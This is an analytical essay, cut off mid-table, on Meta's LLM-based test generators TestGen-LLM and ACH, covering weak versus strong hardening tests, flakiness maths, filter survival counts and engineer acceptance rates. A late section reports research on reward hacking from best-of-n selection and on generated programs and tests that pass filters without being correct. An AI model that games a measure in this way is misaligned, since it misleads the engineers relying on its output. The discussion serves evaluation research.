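A test that passes every filter has built successfully, passed each time the tool ran it, and either covered a line (TestGen-LLM) or caught a planted fault (ACH) that existing tests missed. A good regression test should also pass because the code is right, and fail when a later change makes the code wrong. Both conditions depend on what the code ought to do, which the filters cannot determine. Harman and colleagues defined these conditions formally, and their definitions help separate what each filter checks from what must be assumed.

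### Weak and strong hardening tests

Let *R* be the current version of the code, which Harman and colleagues call a revision, and let *t* be a test. Passes(*t*, *R*) means that *t* passes on *R*, and Fails(*t*, *R*) means that it fails. Oracle(*t*, *R*) is the result *t* should have, which is "pass" if the behaviour it tests is right in *R* and "fail" if it is wrong. The definitions assume that engineers have settled on what is right, although they sometimes disagree.

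A *hardening test* protects the code against at least one future fault:

Hardening(*t*, *R*) ⇔ Passes(*t*, *R*) ∧ ∃*R′* [Parent(*R′*) = *R* ∧ Fails(*t*, *R′*) ∧ Oracle(*t*, *R′*) = fail]

In words, the test passes on the current code, and there is some possible next revision *R′* on which it fails and ought to fail. This is the weak form of the definition, because the test may be passing on code that is already wrong. The strong form rules that out:

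SHardening(*t*, *R*) ⇔ Hardening(*t*, *R*) ∧ Oracle(*t*, *R*) = pass

A *strictly weak* hardening test meets the weak definition but not the strong one. It passes on the current code when it should fail.

Harman and colleagues illustrate this with a product database in which each new product should start with an empty list of supplier locations. A test creates a product, fetches its list as `locs` and asserts `not locs`. If a later change mistakenly gives new products a supplier, the test fails, so it is a hardening test. But in Python, `not locs` is true both for an empty list and for `None`, which represents the absence of a value. If the current code mistakenly returns `None`, the test passes despite the fault, so it is strictly weak.

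A better assertion is `locs is not None and len(locs) == 0`, which accepts only an empty list. But a test with this assertion fails on the faulty code, so TestGen-LLM and ACH would both discard it at the pass filter, while the looser test would pass that filter.

### Three tests for a discount

Suppose the web shop also has a function that works out what a customer pays for an item:

```
final_price(price, member):
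    if price <= 0:
        return 0
    return price * 0.9 if member else price
```

`final_price` returns 0 for prices of zero or less and takes 10% off for members. The only existing test, `assert final_price(100, False) == 100`, uses a non-member and runs every line except `return 0`.

A language model now proposes three tests:

- **Test a** calls `final_price(-5, False)` and has no assertion.
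- **Test b** is `assert final_price(0, False) == 0`.
- **Test c** is `assert final_price(100, True) == 90`.

The table compares each of them with the existing test alone. It includes two mutants that the existing test misses, one with `return price` in place of `return 0` and one that gives members 20% off.

| Check | Test a | Test b | Test c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passes five times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
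| Runs a new line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kills the `return price` mutant | No | No | No |
| Kills the 20% mutant | No | No | Yes |

A test that builds is compatible with the current code, but it may not be useful. It will also stop building if an engineer renames a function it calls.

The coverage filter would keep test a or test b and discard test c. But a test that runs a faulty line catches the fault only if it uses an input for which the fault changes the result, and checks that result. Test a uses such an input, since the first mutant returns -5 instead of 0, but it doesn't check the result. Test b checks the result, but at a price of 0 the mutant also returns 0. Test b would pass even if an engineer deleted the check for zero and negative prices, because the last line also returns 0 when the price is 0.

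The test `assert final_price(-5, False) == 0` would kill the first mutant. TestGen-LLM would keep it if it came before test a. But if test a, which checks nothing, is already in the test class, the tool discards the new test because it covers no new lines.

Test a still has some value because it would fail if a later change made the function crash on negative prices. Alshahwan and colleagues make this point about the assertion-free tests that TestGen-LLM produced in practice, which can rely on the implicit oracle that a crash is a failure. In test frameworks such as JUnit, an unhandled error makes a test fail, so Harman and colleagues go too far when they argue that a test whose assertion is always true can add coverage yet be guaranteed never to reveal a bug. Test a meets their own definition of a hardening test, because the next revision could be one that crashes.

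The weak definition is therefore easy to meet, because almost any test that calls the code could rightly fail on some future version of it. It is more useful to know which faults the test would catch. ACH checks this for one fault by producing a version of the code that contains it. If *M* is the 20% mutant, ACH runs test *c* on both *R* and *M* to verify Passes(*c*, *R*) and Fails(*c*, *M*).

Killing one mutant does not show that a test catches similar faults. Test c requires a price of exactly 90, but the looser assertion `final_price(100, True) > 85` also kills the 20% mutant, which returns 80, so ACH would accept either test. If a later mistake cut the discount to 5%, the function would return 95, and only test c would fail.

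### When the code is already wrong

Suppose the shop's membership terms set the discount at 15%, so a member should pay 85 for an item priced at 100. The code has been wrong all along. Test c still builds, passes every time and kills the 20% mutant, so it would satisfy every automatic check in ACH.

| Member discount in the next revision | Result of test c | Result it ought to have |
|---|---|---|
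| 10%, unchanged | Pass | Fail |
| 20%, a new mistake | Fail | Fail |
| 15%, the correct rate | Fail | Pass |

Test c is a hardening test because it would rightly fail on the 20% version, and it is strictly weak because it passes on the current code. The last row is the most harmful because the test fails when an engineer corrects the discount. An engineer who trusts the test may undo the correction. Harman and colleagues list this case among the possible outcomes, as a strictly weak test that wrongly flags a fix as a new failure.

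The supplier-list test is less harmful than test c, although the definition puts both in the same class. It misses the existing bug, but it would still pass after an engineer replaced `None` with an empty list. Test c would fail once the bug was fixed, because its assertion contains the wrong answer.

The test `assert final_price(100, True) == 85` would expose the bug, but it fails on the current code, so both systems discard it. This is the Regression Only Trap, and it applies to mistakes made minutes ago as well as bugs that are years old. Foster and colleagues list ACH's inability to detect existing faults as an open problem. They warn that a method for inferring the right answers would need high precision, or engineers would waste time on false alarms. Meta's tests designed to fail on new changes are meant to avoid this trap.

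The effect of the pass filter depends on whether the code is right. If members should get 10% off, the filter removes every test that asserts a member pays anything other than 90. If they should get 15% off, the filter removes the correct tests, and every surviving test that asserts an exact price for this case is wrong.

How often this happens depends partly on where the model gets its expected values. Most of TestGen-LLM's prompts, and all of ACH's, include the class under test, so a model can copy the 10% rate from the code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), an experiment on 24 Java repositories, found that tests from language models mainly captured what the program did rather than what it should do. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, treats assertions that agree with faulty code as a central unsolved problem. A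 model that copies its expected values from the code may seldom propose the test that expects 85, so removing the pass filter would not be enough to find the bug.

ACH can verify that a test passes on the existing class and fails on the mutant, but it doesn't check which version is correct. Its prompt describes the existing class as the "original correct class" and the mutant as faulty. If the model happened to change the discount to 15% when asked to introduce a fault, it would have written the correct version. Test c would kill this mutant too, and ACH would report that the test catches a fault.

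When an engineer *refactors* code, reorganising it without changing what it does, current behaviour is the right standard even if it contains a bug. Refactoring `final_price` should leave the 10% discount alone, so test c should fail if the price changes. In *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering*, Alshahwan and colleagues point out that existing tests can therefore check a refactoring automatically. Harman and colleagues suggest that generated tests might even be safe to use without human review if they are used only to check a refactoring and then thrown away. Test c becomes a problem when it stays in the code base and someone tries to fix the discount.

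### What five passing runs show

TestGen-LLM treats a test as reliable if it passes five times out of five. Suppose a flaky test fails with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent. The probability that it passes all five is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

A test that fails 10% of the time passes all five runs with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and one that fails 1% of the time does so with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

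*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates how many runs it takes to expose a flaky test with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Meta's filter needs only one failure to expose a flaky test, so the number of runs required is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at least 0.95, where *p* is the probability that the test fails on a single run.

| How often the test fails | Chance of passing all five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
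|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 2,995 |

Five runs meet the 95% standard only for tests that fail at least 45% of the time. The filter therefore removes most tests that fail about half the time but misses most that fail only occasionally. Those occasional failures still matter in a large code base. If engineers run a test that fails 1% of the time on 1,000 correct changes, it will raise about ten false alarms.

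More runs improve the chance of catching a flaky test, but only slowly. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that even 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000. It recommends a few runs for each code change, more overnight, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. By that standard, five runs are a sensible quick screen for a new unit test, but they don't support the statement by Alshahwan and colleagues that a test that passes them is "guaranteed to provide reliable signal".

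The calculation also assumes that each run is independent and has the same chance of passing. As Böhme (2018) explains in *Assurance in Software Testing*, this is reasonable when a test's result depends on chance, such as the order in which parallel parts of a program run. The assumption fails when the result depends on some state of the program or its surroundings that changes between runs. For example, a test that works only on weekdays will pass on a Tuesday afternoon whether it is run five times or 500. Böhme's remedy is to save and restore the complete state of the machine, so that each run starts from the same point. That makes the results consistent, but if the saved state is from a Tuesday, the runs still won't show what happens on a Saturday.

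Flakiness can also produce a false kill. For example, a test unrelated to the planted fault might fail at random 10% of the time. If a tool runs it five times on the original code and once on the mutant, the test appears to kill the mutant with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 6%. Requiring five failures in a row on the mutant would reduce this to about six in a million.

### Is the improvement guaranteed?

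Alshahwan and colleagues write that any test passing all of TestGen-LLM's filters is guaranteed to improve the existing test class. Harman and colleagues argue more generally that adding tests can only improve a test suite, as long as no existing test depends on the new ones. These claims rest on several premises, some much safer than others.

One premise is that adding a test takes nothing away. Let *F*(*T*) be the set of future revisions on which at least one test in the suite *T* fails. If the tests are independent, adding a test *t* gives

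*F*(*T* ∪ {*t*}) = *F*(*T*) ∪ *F*({*t*}).

As with coverage, adding a test takes nothing away, so the suite still catches every faulty revision it used to catch and may catch more. But *F*(*T*) also includes correct revisions on which a test wrongly fails. By the same equation, a new test cannot remove any of those false alarms and may add more, which can make the suite's failures less trustworthy. If the shop adopts test c, the suite will fail on a mistaken change to 20%, but also on the correct change to 15%.

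Harman and colleagues recognise this drawback. They define a *perfect precision* hardening test as one that is right every time it fails, and they show how hard this is to achieve. Suppose a function cannot handle null (an empty value), and a test fails whenever other code passes it null. The test seems unable to be wrong, but if an engineer later improves the function to handle null, the test will fail on good code. They conclude that the decision to add tests rests on a belief that future catches will outweigh future false alarms. That belief is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and no filter in either system measures future catches or false alarms.

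Another premise is that added coverage is worth having. TestGen-LLM can verify that a test runs a previously uncovered line, but this is weak evidence that the test is useful, because it can only detect a crash on that line. Harman and colleagues add that the newly covered code may not matter, for instance because no user ever runs it.

ACH has a better case on this premise. If the mutant really is faulty, a test that kills it lets the suite catch a fault it would have missed. Catching faults is the purpose of a regression test, though engineers might never introduce this particular one.

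The claim also depends on the new test being reliable, which five runs only partly support, and on the current behaviour being correct, which neither system checks automatically. If that behaviour is wrong, ACH can correctly report that test c catches a new fault even though the test would fail if someone fixed an old one.

What the filters do establish is useful to a reviewer, but calling it an improvement requires knowledge of what the code should do.

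### The engineer as oracle

Harman and colleagues agree that the filters lack this knowledge and say the reviewing engineer supplies it. The engineer decides whether the test should pass on the current code. If it should, a weak hardening test is also a strong one. In their view, this check may take seconds and prevents a good deal of later confusion.

Tests fall into categories according to their behaviour on two consecutive revisions. On the older revision, a test may be a strong hardening test, a strictly weak one or neither. On the newer revision, it may fail rightly, fail wrongly or not fail. Excluding tests that do nothing on either revision leaves eight categories, five of which can mislead an engineer. Review is meant to remove the tests in three of those five, which are all strictly weak hardening tests. The other two consist of tests that fail wrongly on the newer revision, and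 someone reviewing the older revision cannot always foresee those failures.

Three in five is a proportion of categories, not of misleading tests. The share of misleading tests that review removes depends on how common each category is and how often engineers judge correctly.

With TestGen-LLM, the engineer must also judge whether the test is likely to catch a future regression. This is easy for test a, which visibly lacks an assertion. Test b is harder to judge because its assertion is correct, and the engineer has to realise that 0 is the only price at which returning the price unchanged still gives the right result. That requires thinking of possible faults, which mutation testing automates.

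With ACH, the planted fault settles that question, and the engineer only has to decide whether the test is right to pass. For test c, that means remembering or looking up the membership terms, which specify a 15% discount. The code applies 10%, the test expects 90, and the diff summary presents a different discount as the fault. These agree, but they all come from the code, so their agreement is no evidence that 10% is correct.

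Two experiments outside Meta suggest that such judgements are harder than Harman and colleagues imply. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, gave 54 graduate students tests that a tool had generated from two open-source projects. The projects contained deliberately inserted faults, and the tool wrote whatever the code returned into its assertions, so some tests treated a faulty result as correct, as test c does. Each student judged 15 tests, with access to the full project and to comments describing the intended behaviour.

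The median student wrongly accepted 33% of the fault-preserving tests and wrongly rejected 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. The median time per test was 118 seconds in one project and 86 seconds in the other. On average, students identified 77% of the fault-preserving tests in one project and 60% in the other.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw short functions with descriptions of each function's intended behaviour, and judged assertions that language models had written about the results. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it didn't help identify mistakes. They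 took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Explanations that omitted part of what the assertion required made participants more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than a complete explanation did. This is a reason to be cautious about diff summaries, although a summary that shows a concrete fault gives a reviewer more useful information than a paraphrase of the assertion.

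Neither experiment closely matches review at Meta. Kaufman and colleagues used general statements that had to hold for every input, which are harder to judge than a test with one input and one expected answer. They also asked participants to assume that the function was correct, so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice faulty code. Honfi and Micskei's task was closer to review at Meta, but the participants were students working on unfamiliar projects.

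Meta's engineers often review tests for code that they or their team recently worked on. That familiarity should make their reviews faster, and they are more likely to know what the code is for. But it helps less when a bug comes from a misunderstanding. An engineer who wrote `0.9` because they mistakenly believed members get 10% off will probably also approve a test that expects a member to pay 90 on an order of 100.

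## How many generated tests survive the filters

Engineers see only the small minority of generated tests that survive the filters. When Meta deployed TestGen-LLM in late 2023, about one attempt in 25 produced a test that built, passed five times and covered a new line. A year later, ACH made 31,677 mutants and ended up with 571 tests. Such counts are easy to misread because Meta's researchers variously count tests, test classes and mutants.

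### Tests or test classes?

For their experiment on 86 Instagram components, Alshahwan and colleagues report the share of test classes that gained at least one new test at each stage.

| At least one new test | Share of the 86 classes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Built | 75% | 65 |
| Also passed reliably | 57% | 49 |
| Also added line coverage | 25% | 22 |

The coverage filter had the largest effect. Fewer than half of the classes with a reliable new test had one that ran a line the existing tests missed.

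The paper's abstract gives the same three percentages as shares of individual test cases, not classes. Both can't be right, and the other numbers fit classes much better. With 86 classes, four prompts and two models, the experiment had 688 combinations. If each had produced one test, a survival rate of 25% would have left 172 tests, but only 13 from LLM1 and 16 from LLM2 survived. Alshahwan and colleagues also report that only about 4% of suggested tests passed every filter, even at the best temperatures. They explain in a footnote that the rate per test is usually much lower than the rate per class because the tool can make many attempts on one class.

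The two rates are easy to connect if every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. The probability that a class gains at least one test from *k* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.04, one attempt per class would improve 4% of classes, seven would improve about 25%, and 50 would improve about 87%. The share of improved classes therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the quality of the tests.

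Confusing shares of classes with shares of tests makes the tool look better than it was. Alshahwan and colleagues compare their 57% favourably with earlier findings that 29% of tests from a tool called TeCo and about a third of those from ChatGPT could run. The earlier figures are shares of tests, so the comparison doesn't hold if the 57% is a share of classes. *Beyond Code Generation* (September 2026) repeats the error, giving Meta's three percentages as shares of generated test cases.

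Newer experiments report results for individual outputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), four models, each using four ways of generating tests, produced 14,320 results for 895 units of code, and 72.1% of the results compiled and ran. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about half of the tests from plain prompting passed. Both figures count tests whether or not they add coverage to an existing suite, so neither is comparable with Meta's 4%.

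The Instagram experiment also suggests that success depended heavily on the class. LLM1 improved about 13 classes, LLM2 about 16, and together they improved about 22 different classes, so both improved roughly seven of the same ones. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been two or three. Nine of LLM1's 13 tests also turned up under more than one prompt, as did six of LLM2's 16.

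### One surviving test in 25 attempts

In the deployment between October and December 2023, 490 of 8,996 attempts succeeded on Facebook (5.4%) and 831 of 23,535 on Instagram (3.5%). Across both platforms, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts succeeded, or about one in 25. Alshahwan and colleagues break down most of these attempts by model.

| Platform | Model | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
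| Facebook | LLM1 | 719 | 47 | 15 |
| Facebook | LLM2 | 8,146 | 443 | 18 |
| Instagram | LLM1 | 2,454 | 116 | 21 |
| Instagram | LLM2 | 20,508 | 714 | 29 |

The paper's tables add up to different totals, such as 31,827 attempts in the breakdown by model and 36,069 in the breakdown by temperature. The difference hardly affects the overall result, since there are between 24 and 27 attempts per success whichever total is used. None of the tables shows how many attempts failed at each filter.

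Not every test that passed the filters reached an engineer. At the three test-a-thons, TestGen-LLM produced 339 diffs with one test each, about a quarter of the number of successful attempts. The published counts don't show what happened to the other successful attempts.

TestGen-LLM improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it was applied to, or 9.9%. This matches the 10% given in the body of the paper but not the 11.5% in the abstract, which would be about 228 classes.

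The tool made about 16 attempts per class on average. If each attempt had independently had a 4% chance of success, about half of the classes would have improved, but only a tenth did. The successes were concentrated in a few classes, averaging nearly seven for each class that improved. One likely reason is that some classes have easy gaps to fill, such as an untested early return, while others have none or need complicated mocks. Another is that most attempts used a temperature of zero, at which a model tends to repeat itself, so if it failed on a class once, it would probably fail again.

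The same pattern appears when language models solve mathematics problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try across 128 problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. The expected share was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

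### Why coverage gets harder to add

A coverage filter becomes harder to pass as the test suite grows, although its rule stays the same. Once the web shop has its tests for `fee(80)` and `fee(10)`, every later test of the delivery-fee function fails the filter, however good it is.

Alshahwan and colleagues describe coverage as growing with the logarithm of the number of tests. On that curve, going from ten tests to 11 adds about a seventh as much coverage as going from one to two. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so it can't follow the curve forever, but the early gains are still the largest.

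This didn't matter in the offline experiment, because the team added none of the new tests to the code base and so compared every candidate with the same existing tests. In deployment, each accepted test made it harder for the next one to pass. The Instagram test-a-thon in December 2023 was especially hard because TestGen-LLM ran on directories that engineers and the tool had already worked on in November.

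The deployment results are a poor guide to which settings work best. A setting that engineers use often will be tried on more code that earlier tests already cover, which lowers its success rate even if it works as well as the others.

At a temperature of 0.4, 16 of 334 attempts succeeded (4.8%), compared with 1,215 of 30,483 at zero (4.0%). But with only 334 attempts, the true rate at 0.4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%. Success rates were much lower at the neighbouring settings, 1.5% at 0.3 and 0.8% at 0.5, and there is no obvious reason why 0.4 should be special. At 0.2, the rate was only 0.6% in deployment, although it had almost matched the rate at zero in the offline experiment. Engineers could also choose their own settings, so different temperatures may have been used on different classes.

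LLM1 had a higher success rate than LLM2 on both platforms, the opposite of the offline result. LLM2 was the default and made nine times as many attempts, so it was left with most of the later, harder gains. The offline experiment is the fairer comparison because both models started from the same tests, but a difference of three tests is too small to show which was better.

The gap between Facebook and Instagram is just as hard to interpret. Alshahwan and colleagues suggest that the tool did better on Facebook because the models had about ten times as many human-written Kotlin tests to learn from there. That may be right, but the tool also made more than twice as many attempts on Instagram and revisited the same directories, which would lower Instagram's rate even if the models had learned both code bases equally well.

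### From 31,677 mutants to 571 tests

ACH has to find a useful fault, or mutant, before it can write a test, so its count starts with mutants. Foster and colleagues applied it to 10,795 Kotlin classes from seven Meta platforms and some code that several of them share.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 31,677 | |
| Built and passed all existing tests | 9,095 | 29% |
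| Labelled non-equivalent by the model | 4,660 | 51% |
| Tests that killed a mutant | 571 | 12% |

ACH dropped 22,582 mutants at the first stage. Some didn't build, but others contained faults that the existing tests already caught, so dropping them was not a failure. The published counts don't separate the two groups.

Of the 4,435 mutants lost at the next stage, 2,246 were exact copies of the original class. The model labelled another 1,016 equivalent and gave no answer for the remaining 1,173.

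The last stage is more concerning because ACH produced no killing test for nearly nine in ten of the remaining mutants. Some were equivalent mutants that the detector had missed. Using their hand-checked sample, Foster and colleagues estimate that about 3,897 of the 4,660 were non-equivalent, which raises the success rate to 15%. That still leaves more than 3,000 planted faults that no existing or new test caught. Some of these may never affect a result that a test can check, since the researchers counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed any value inside the code.

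ACH produced a test for 5.3% of the classes, ranging from 1.6% for Meta's wearable devices to 10.6% for WhatsApp. TestGen-LLM produced tests for 32% of classes in the same comparison, but its task was easier because a test only had to cover any uncovered line. ACH's 12% and TestGen-LLM's 4% are not comparable either, because the first is a share of mutants and the second is a share of attempts to write a test.

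Over ten days in November 2025, Becker and colleagues ran both systems on code that engineers were about to change. TestGen-LLM produced 4,499 tests when they only had to build and pass, and 1,440 when they also had to add coverage. ACH produced 754 tests that killed mutants. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't give a success rate, but the coverage requirement seems to have removed about two thirds of the working tests.

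### The 277 tests that added no coverage

TestGen-LLM's last filter would have rejected 277 of ACH's 571 tests (49%) because they added no line coverage. The proportion was 36% on WhatsApp (48 of 135 tests), 63% on Instagram (77 of 122, though the paper prints 55%) and 71% on wearable devices (32 of 45). At least a fifth of the tests on every platform would have failed this filter, though the proportions for platforms with few tests are weak evidence on their own.

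A coverage filter would reject the tests that caught these 277 faults, but it might keep another test that runs a new line and happens to catch one of the same faults. Foster and colleagues therefore treat 277 as an upper limit on the number of faults caught by ACH that a coverage filter would miss.

The other 294 tests added coverage, even though ACH did not require it. Existing tests cannot catch a fault in a line they never run, and a new test must run that line to catch the fault. Looking for missed faults therefore uncovers many of the same gaps as looking for missed lines.

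### What selection does to a flawed criterion

When a tool generates many candidates and keeps the few that meet a criterion, those that meet it for the wrong reason can be much more common among the survivors than among all the candidates. This can happen without any training, and ACH's mutants are a measurable example.

An exact copy of the original class passes ACH's survival check unless a test is flaky, so the 2,246 copies that Foster and colleagues counted should be nearly all the copies that the model wrote. Copies made up 7% of the mutants it generated but 25% of those that passed. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the share rose because the filter kept almost every copy and discarded most of the other mutants.

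TestGen-LLM's filters can favour weak tests in the same way. A test with a wrong expected value fails and is discarded, while a test with no assertion can only fail by crashing. If 5% of candidates had no assertion, and 8% of those survived compared with 4% of the rest, tests without assertions would make up 9.5% of the survivors, nearly double their original share. Alshahwan and colleagues found such tests among the survivors but don't report how common they were among the rejected candidates, so the size of this effect at Meta is unknown.

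Generating more candidates does not solve the problem. Iyengar derives a formula for systems that sample many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are good, *a* the probability that the checker accepts a good candidate, and *b* the probability that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted candidates that are good is

*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

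The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept at least one candidate, but they don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be good. The result assumes that attempts on the same task are independent.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 candidate tests are useful, and that the filters keep 30% of the useful ones and 1% of the others. Then 30 useful tests and nine useless ones survive, so 77% of the survivors are useful. The overall survival rate is 3.9%, close to TestGen-LLM's. With 10,000 candidates, the useful share is still 77%, but engineers have 90 useless tests to review.

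The result is worse when good candidates are rare. If only 20 in 1,000 are useful and the filters work as before, six useful tests and about ten useless ones survive, and the useful share falls to 38%. This could happen in a class where earlier tests already cover the important behaviour. A low survival rate therefore doesn't prove that the surviving tests are good, because it can result from either strict filters or poor candidates.

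Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, where they used unit tests to filter programs written by language models. They generated at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and checked the programs that passed HumanEval's tests against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed HumanEval's tests but failed the hidden ones.

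The proportion of wrong programs among the accepted ones also rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later successes came from harder tasks, where a program was more likely to pass by luck. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best policy for each of the four models studied was to stop after at most five attempts, even ignoring computing time. The filters were tests that people had written to judge programs, so the numbers don't apply to filters that judge tests. But TestGen-LLM also finds its easy gains first, and the later tests that pass its filters may be weaker for the same reason.

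Selection can do more damage when a system ranks candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to capture. The term usually refers to trained behaviour, but *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a form that comes entirely from picking the highest-scoring of many answers, "with not a single weight updated". With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one has about an even chance of being in the top 1% of the model's score distribution, where scoring errors matter most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise and then fall as this selection gets stronger.

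TestGen-LLM's filters are pass-or-fail, so they don't favour a test that covers 1,000 new lines over one that covers a single line. Meta's researchers have considered scoring tests as well. In an October 2024 talk on the approach of Alshahwan and colleagues, Mark Harman showed a slide headed "Filters are fitness functions too", meaning that a filter with a numerical threshold can also supply a score to guide the search for better candidates. If that score were the number of new lines covered, the search would favour tests like the one that covered 1,326 lines in November 2023, as well as tests that cover so much code only because they lack proper mocks.

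## What engineers accepted and what they rejected

After a generated test passes the filters, an engineer decides whether to add it to the code base. Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of TestGen-LLM's tests in 2023, and Foster and colleagues report the same percentage for ACH in 2024. Each figure combines deployments with very different results, and the TestGen-LLM figure excludes more than a fifth of the tests the tool submitted.

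### TestGen-LLM at three test-a-thons

Each of these diffs contained one test. "Abandoned" means that someone closed the diff without adding it to the code base.

| Test-a-thon | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Not reviewed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 61 | 11 |
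| Total | 339 | 196 | 69 | 61 | 13 |

Meta managed the November deployment most closely. The engineer leading the test-a-thon first tried the tool on a component that interested her team. It produced three diffs, all acceptable. She liked how closely the new tests matched the style of the existing ones, and the documented coverage gains made the diffs easy to approve. Meta then used the tool in the main event, where 36 engineers were already spending much of their time on tests for recently refactored code. Engineers accepted 16 of its 17 tests.

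In December, the tool ran on the same Instagram directories and wrote its own diff summaries. Two researchers looked at the diffs before passing them on to engineers, who knew they might receive tests from a language model. The engineers accepted 36 of the 42 diffs, or 86%.

The Facebook deployment was the closest to ordinary use. TestGen-LLM sent its diffs directly to engineers, who had received no training and no explanation of where the tests came from. It was also the only one of the three test-a-thons held outside Instagram, where a group had originally developed the tool. Engineers accepted 144 of the 280 diffs (51%), or 69% of those they either accepted or rejected.

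Acceptance therefore fell as Meta gave the tool less help, though this may not be the cause, because the code and the engineers also changed. Facebook supplied 83% of all the diffs, and its results are still the best guide to how engineers respond when a generated test simply appears in their review queue.

### Where the 73% comes from

The three test-a-thons together give two acceptance rates:

accepted / submitted = 196 / 339 = 58%

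accepted / (accepted + rejected) = 196 / 265 = 74%.

The headline figure of 73% is close to the second rate, but Alshahwan and colleagues don't state its denominator. It may leave out November, since the two December test-a-thons alone give 180 out of 248, which is 73%. Either way, the rate is this high only if it excludes diffs that were withdrawn or that nobody reviewed.

The 58% is the share of the tool's output that ended up in the code base. The 74% is the share of engineers' decisions that were acceptances, and it represents engineers in general only if those who didn't respond would have accepted diffs at the same rate. Some may have been busy or on holiday, while others may have glanced at the diff and seen nothing worth their time. The rate would have been 60% if engineers had rejected all 61 unreviewed diffs and 79% if they had accepted them all.

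Acceptance rates outside Meta also depend on whether they include unreviewed tests. *PALM* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests for programs written in Rust. Its developers submitted 91 tests to eight open-source projects, and the maintainers merged 80, or 88%. The paper reports an acceptance rate of 94% because it counts only the tests that maintainers reviewed. The difference is small because only about six tests went unreviewed.

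The denominator also matters when comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of generated code. Alshahwan and colleagues compare their 73% favourably with an earlier tool at Meta that repaired bugs automatically, where engineers accepted 50% of the recommended fixes. A newer Meta system writes fixes for test failures, and *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers accepted 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 diffs it published over three months. That percentage covers everything the system published, so the fair comparison is with TestGen-LLM's 58%. Engineers still accepted a much larger share of the tests, but accepting a test is less risky because a bad test mostly wastes engineers' time, while a bad fix can break the product.

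The TestGen-LLM paper reports 196 as both the number of accepted diffs and the number of test classes that the tool improved. Several accepted tests could belong to the same class, so an exact match would be a surprising coincidence. The researchers may have counted each accepted diff as one improved class. If so, the tool may have found tests for more than the reported 10% of classes, and its successful attempts were less concentrated than the average of nearly seven per improved class suggests.

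### How many lines the tests added

At the November test-a-thon, TestGen-LLM's 17 tests covered 1,460 new lines, but one test accounted for 1,326 of them. The other 16 added an average of about eight lines each. The published median of 2.5 lines therefore describes a typical test better than the mean of 86. The median of 17 whole numbers can't be 2.5, so the published figure probably describes the 16 tests that engineers accepted.

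The paper ranks TestGen-LLM and the engineers at the event by the number of tests they wrote. The tool came sixth, which the researchers present as evidence that it can compete with people. But this ranking counts a test for one early return the same as a test for a whole feature. The nine engineers in the top ten wrote 201 tests that covered 3,923 lines, or about 20 lines per test. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because it ran on a directory only after an engineer had submitted tests there, so the engineers had the first chance to cover the large gaps.

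Covering one or two more lines can still be useful. In the web shop, the single line `return 5` sets the delivery charge for every order under 50 dollars. But the line counts show that the typical TestGen-LLM test filled a small gap in code that engineers had already tested. The researchers give no line counts for the 180 tests that engineers accepted in December.

### Two teams, two verdicts on ACH

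ACH also began with a small trial, submitting 30 tests for normal code review across six platforms and some code that several apps share. Engineers accepted 23 tests unchanged and four after simple edits, rejected two, and left one unreviewed. They thus accepted 90% of the tests submitted, or 93% of those reviewed, but only 77% of those submitted were ready to use as written. Reviewers found it very helpful to have an example of a fault that each test would catch.

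In the week of 9 December 2024, two teams of six engineers reviewed larger numbers of tests. The Messenger team reviewed two batches of 50. The WhatsApp team asked for 12 tests per person, which they thought they could reasonably review. After finishing those 72, several engineers asked for more because they had found the exercise rewarding, which brought the total to 91.

| Batch | Reviewed | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
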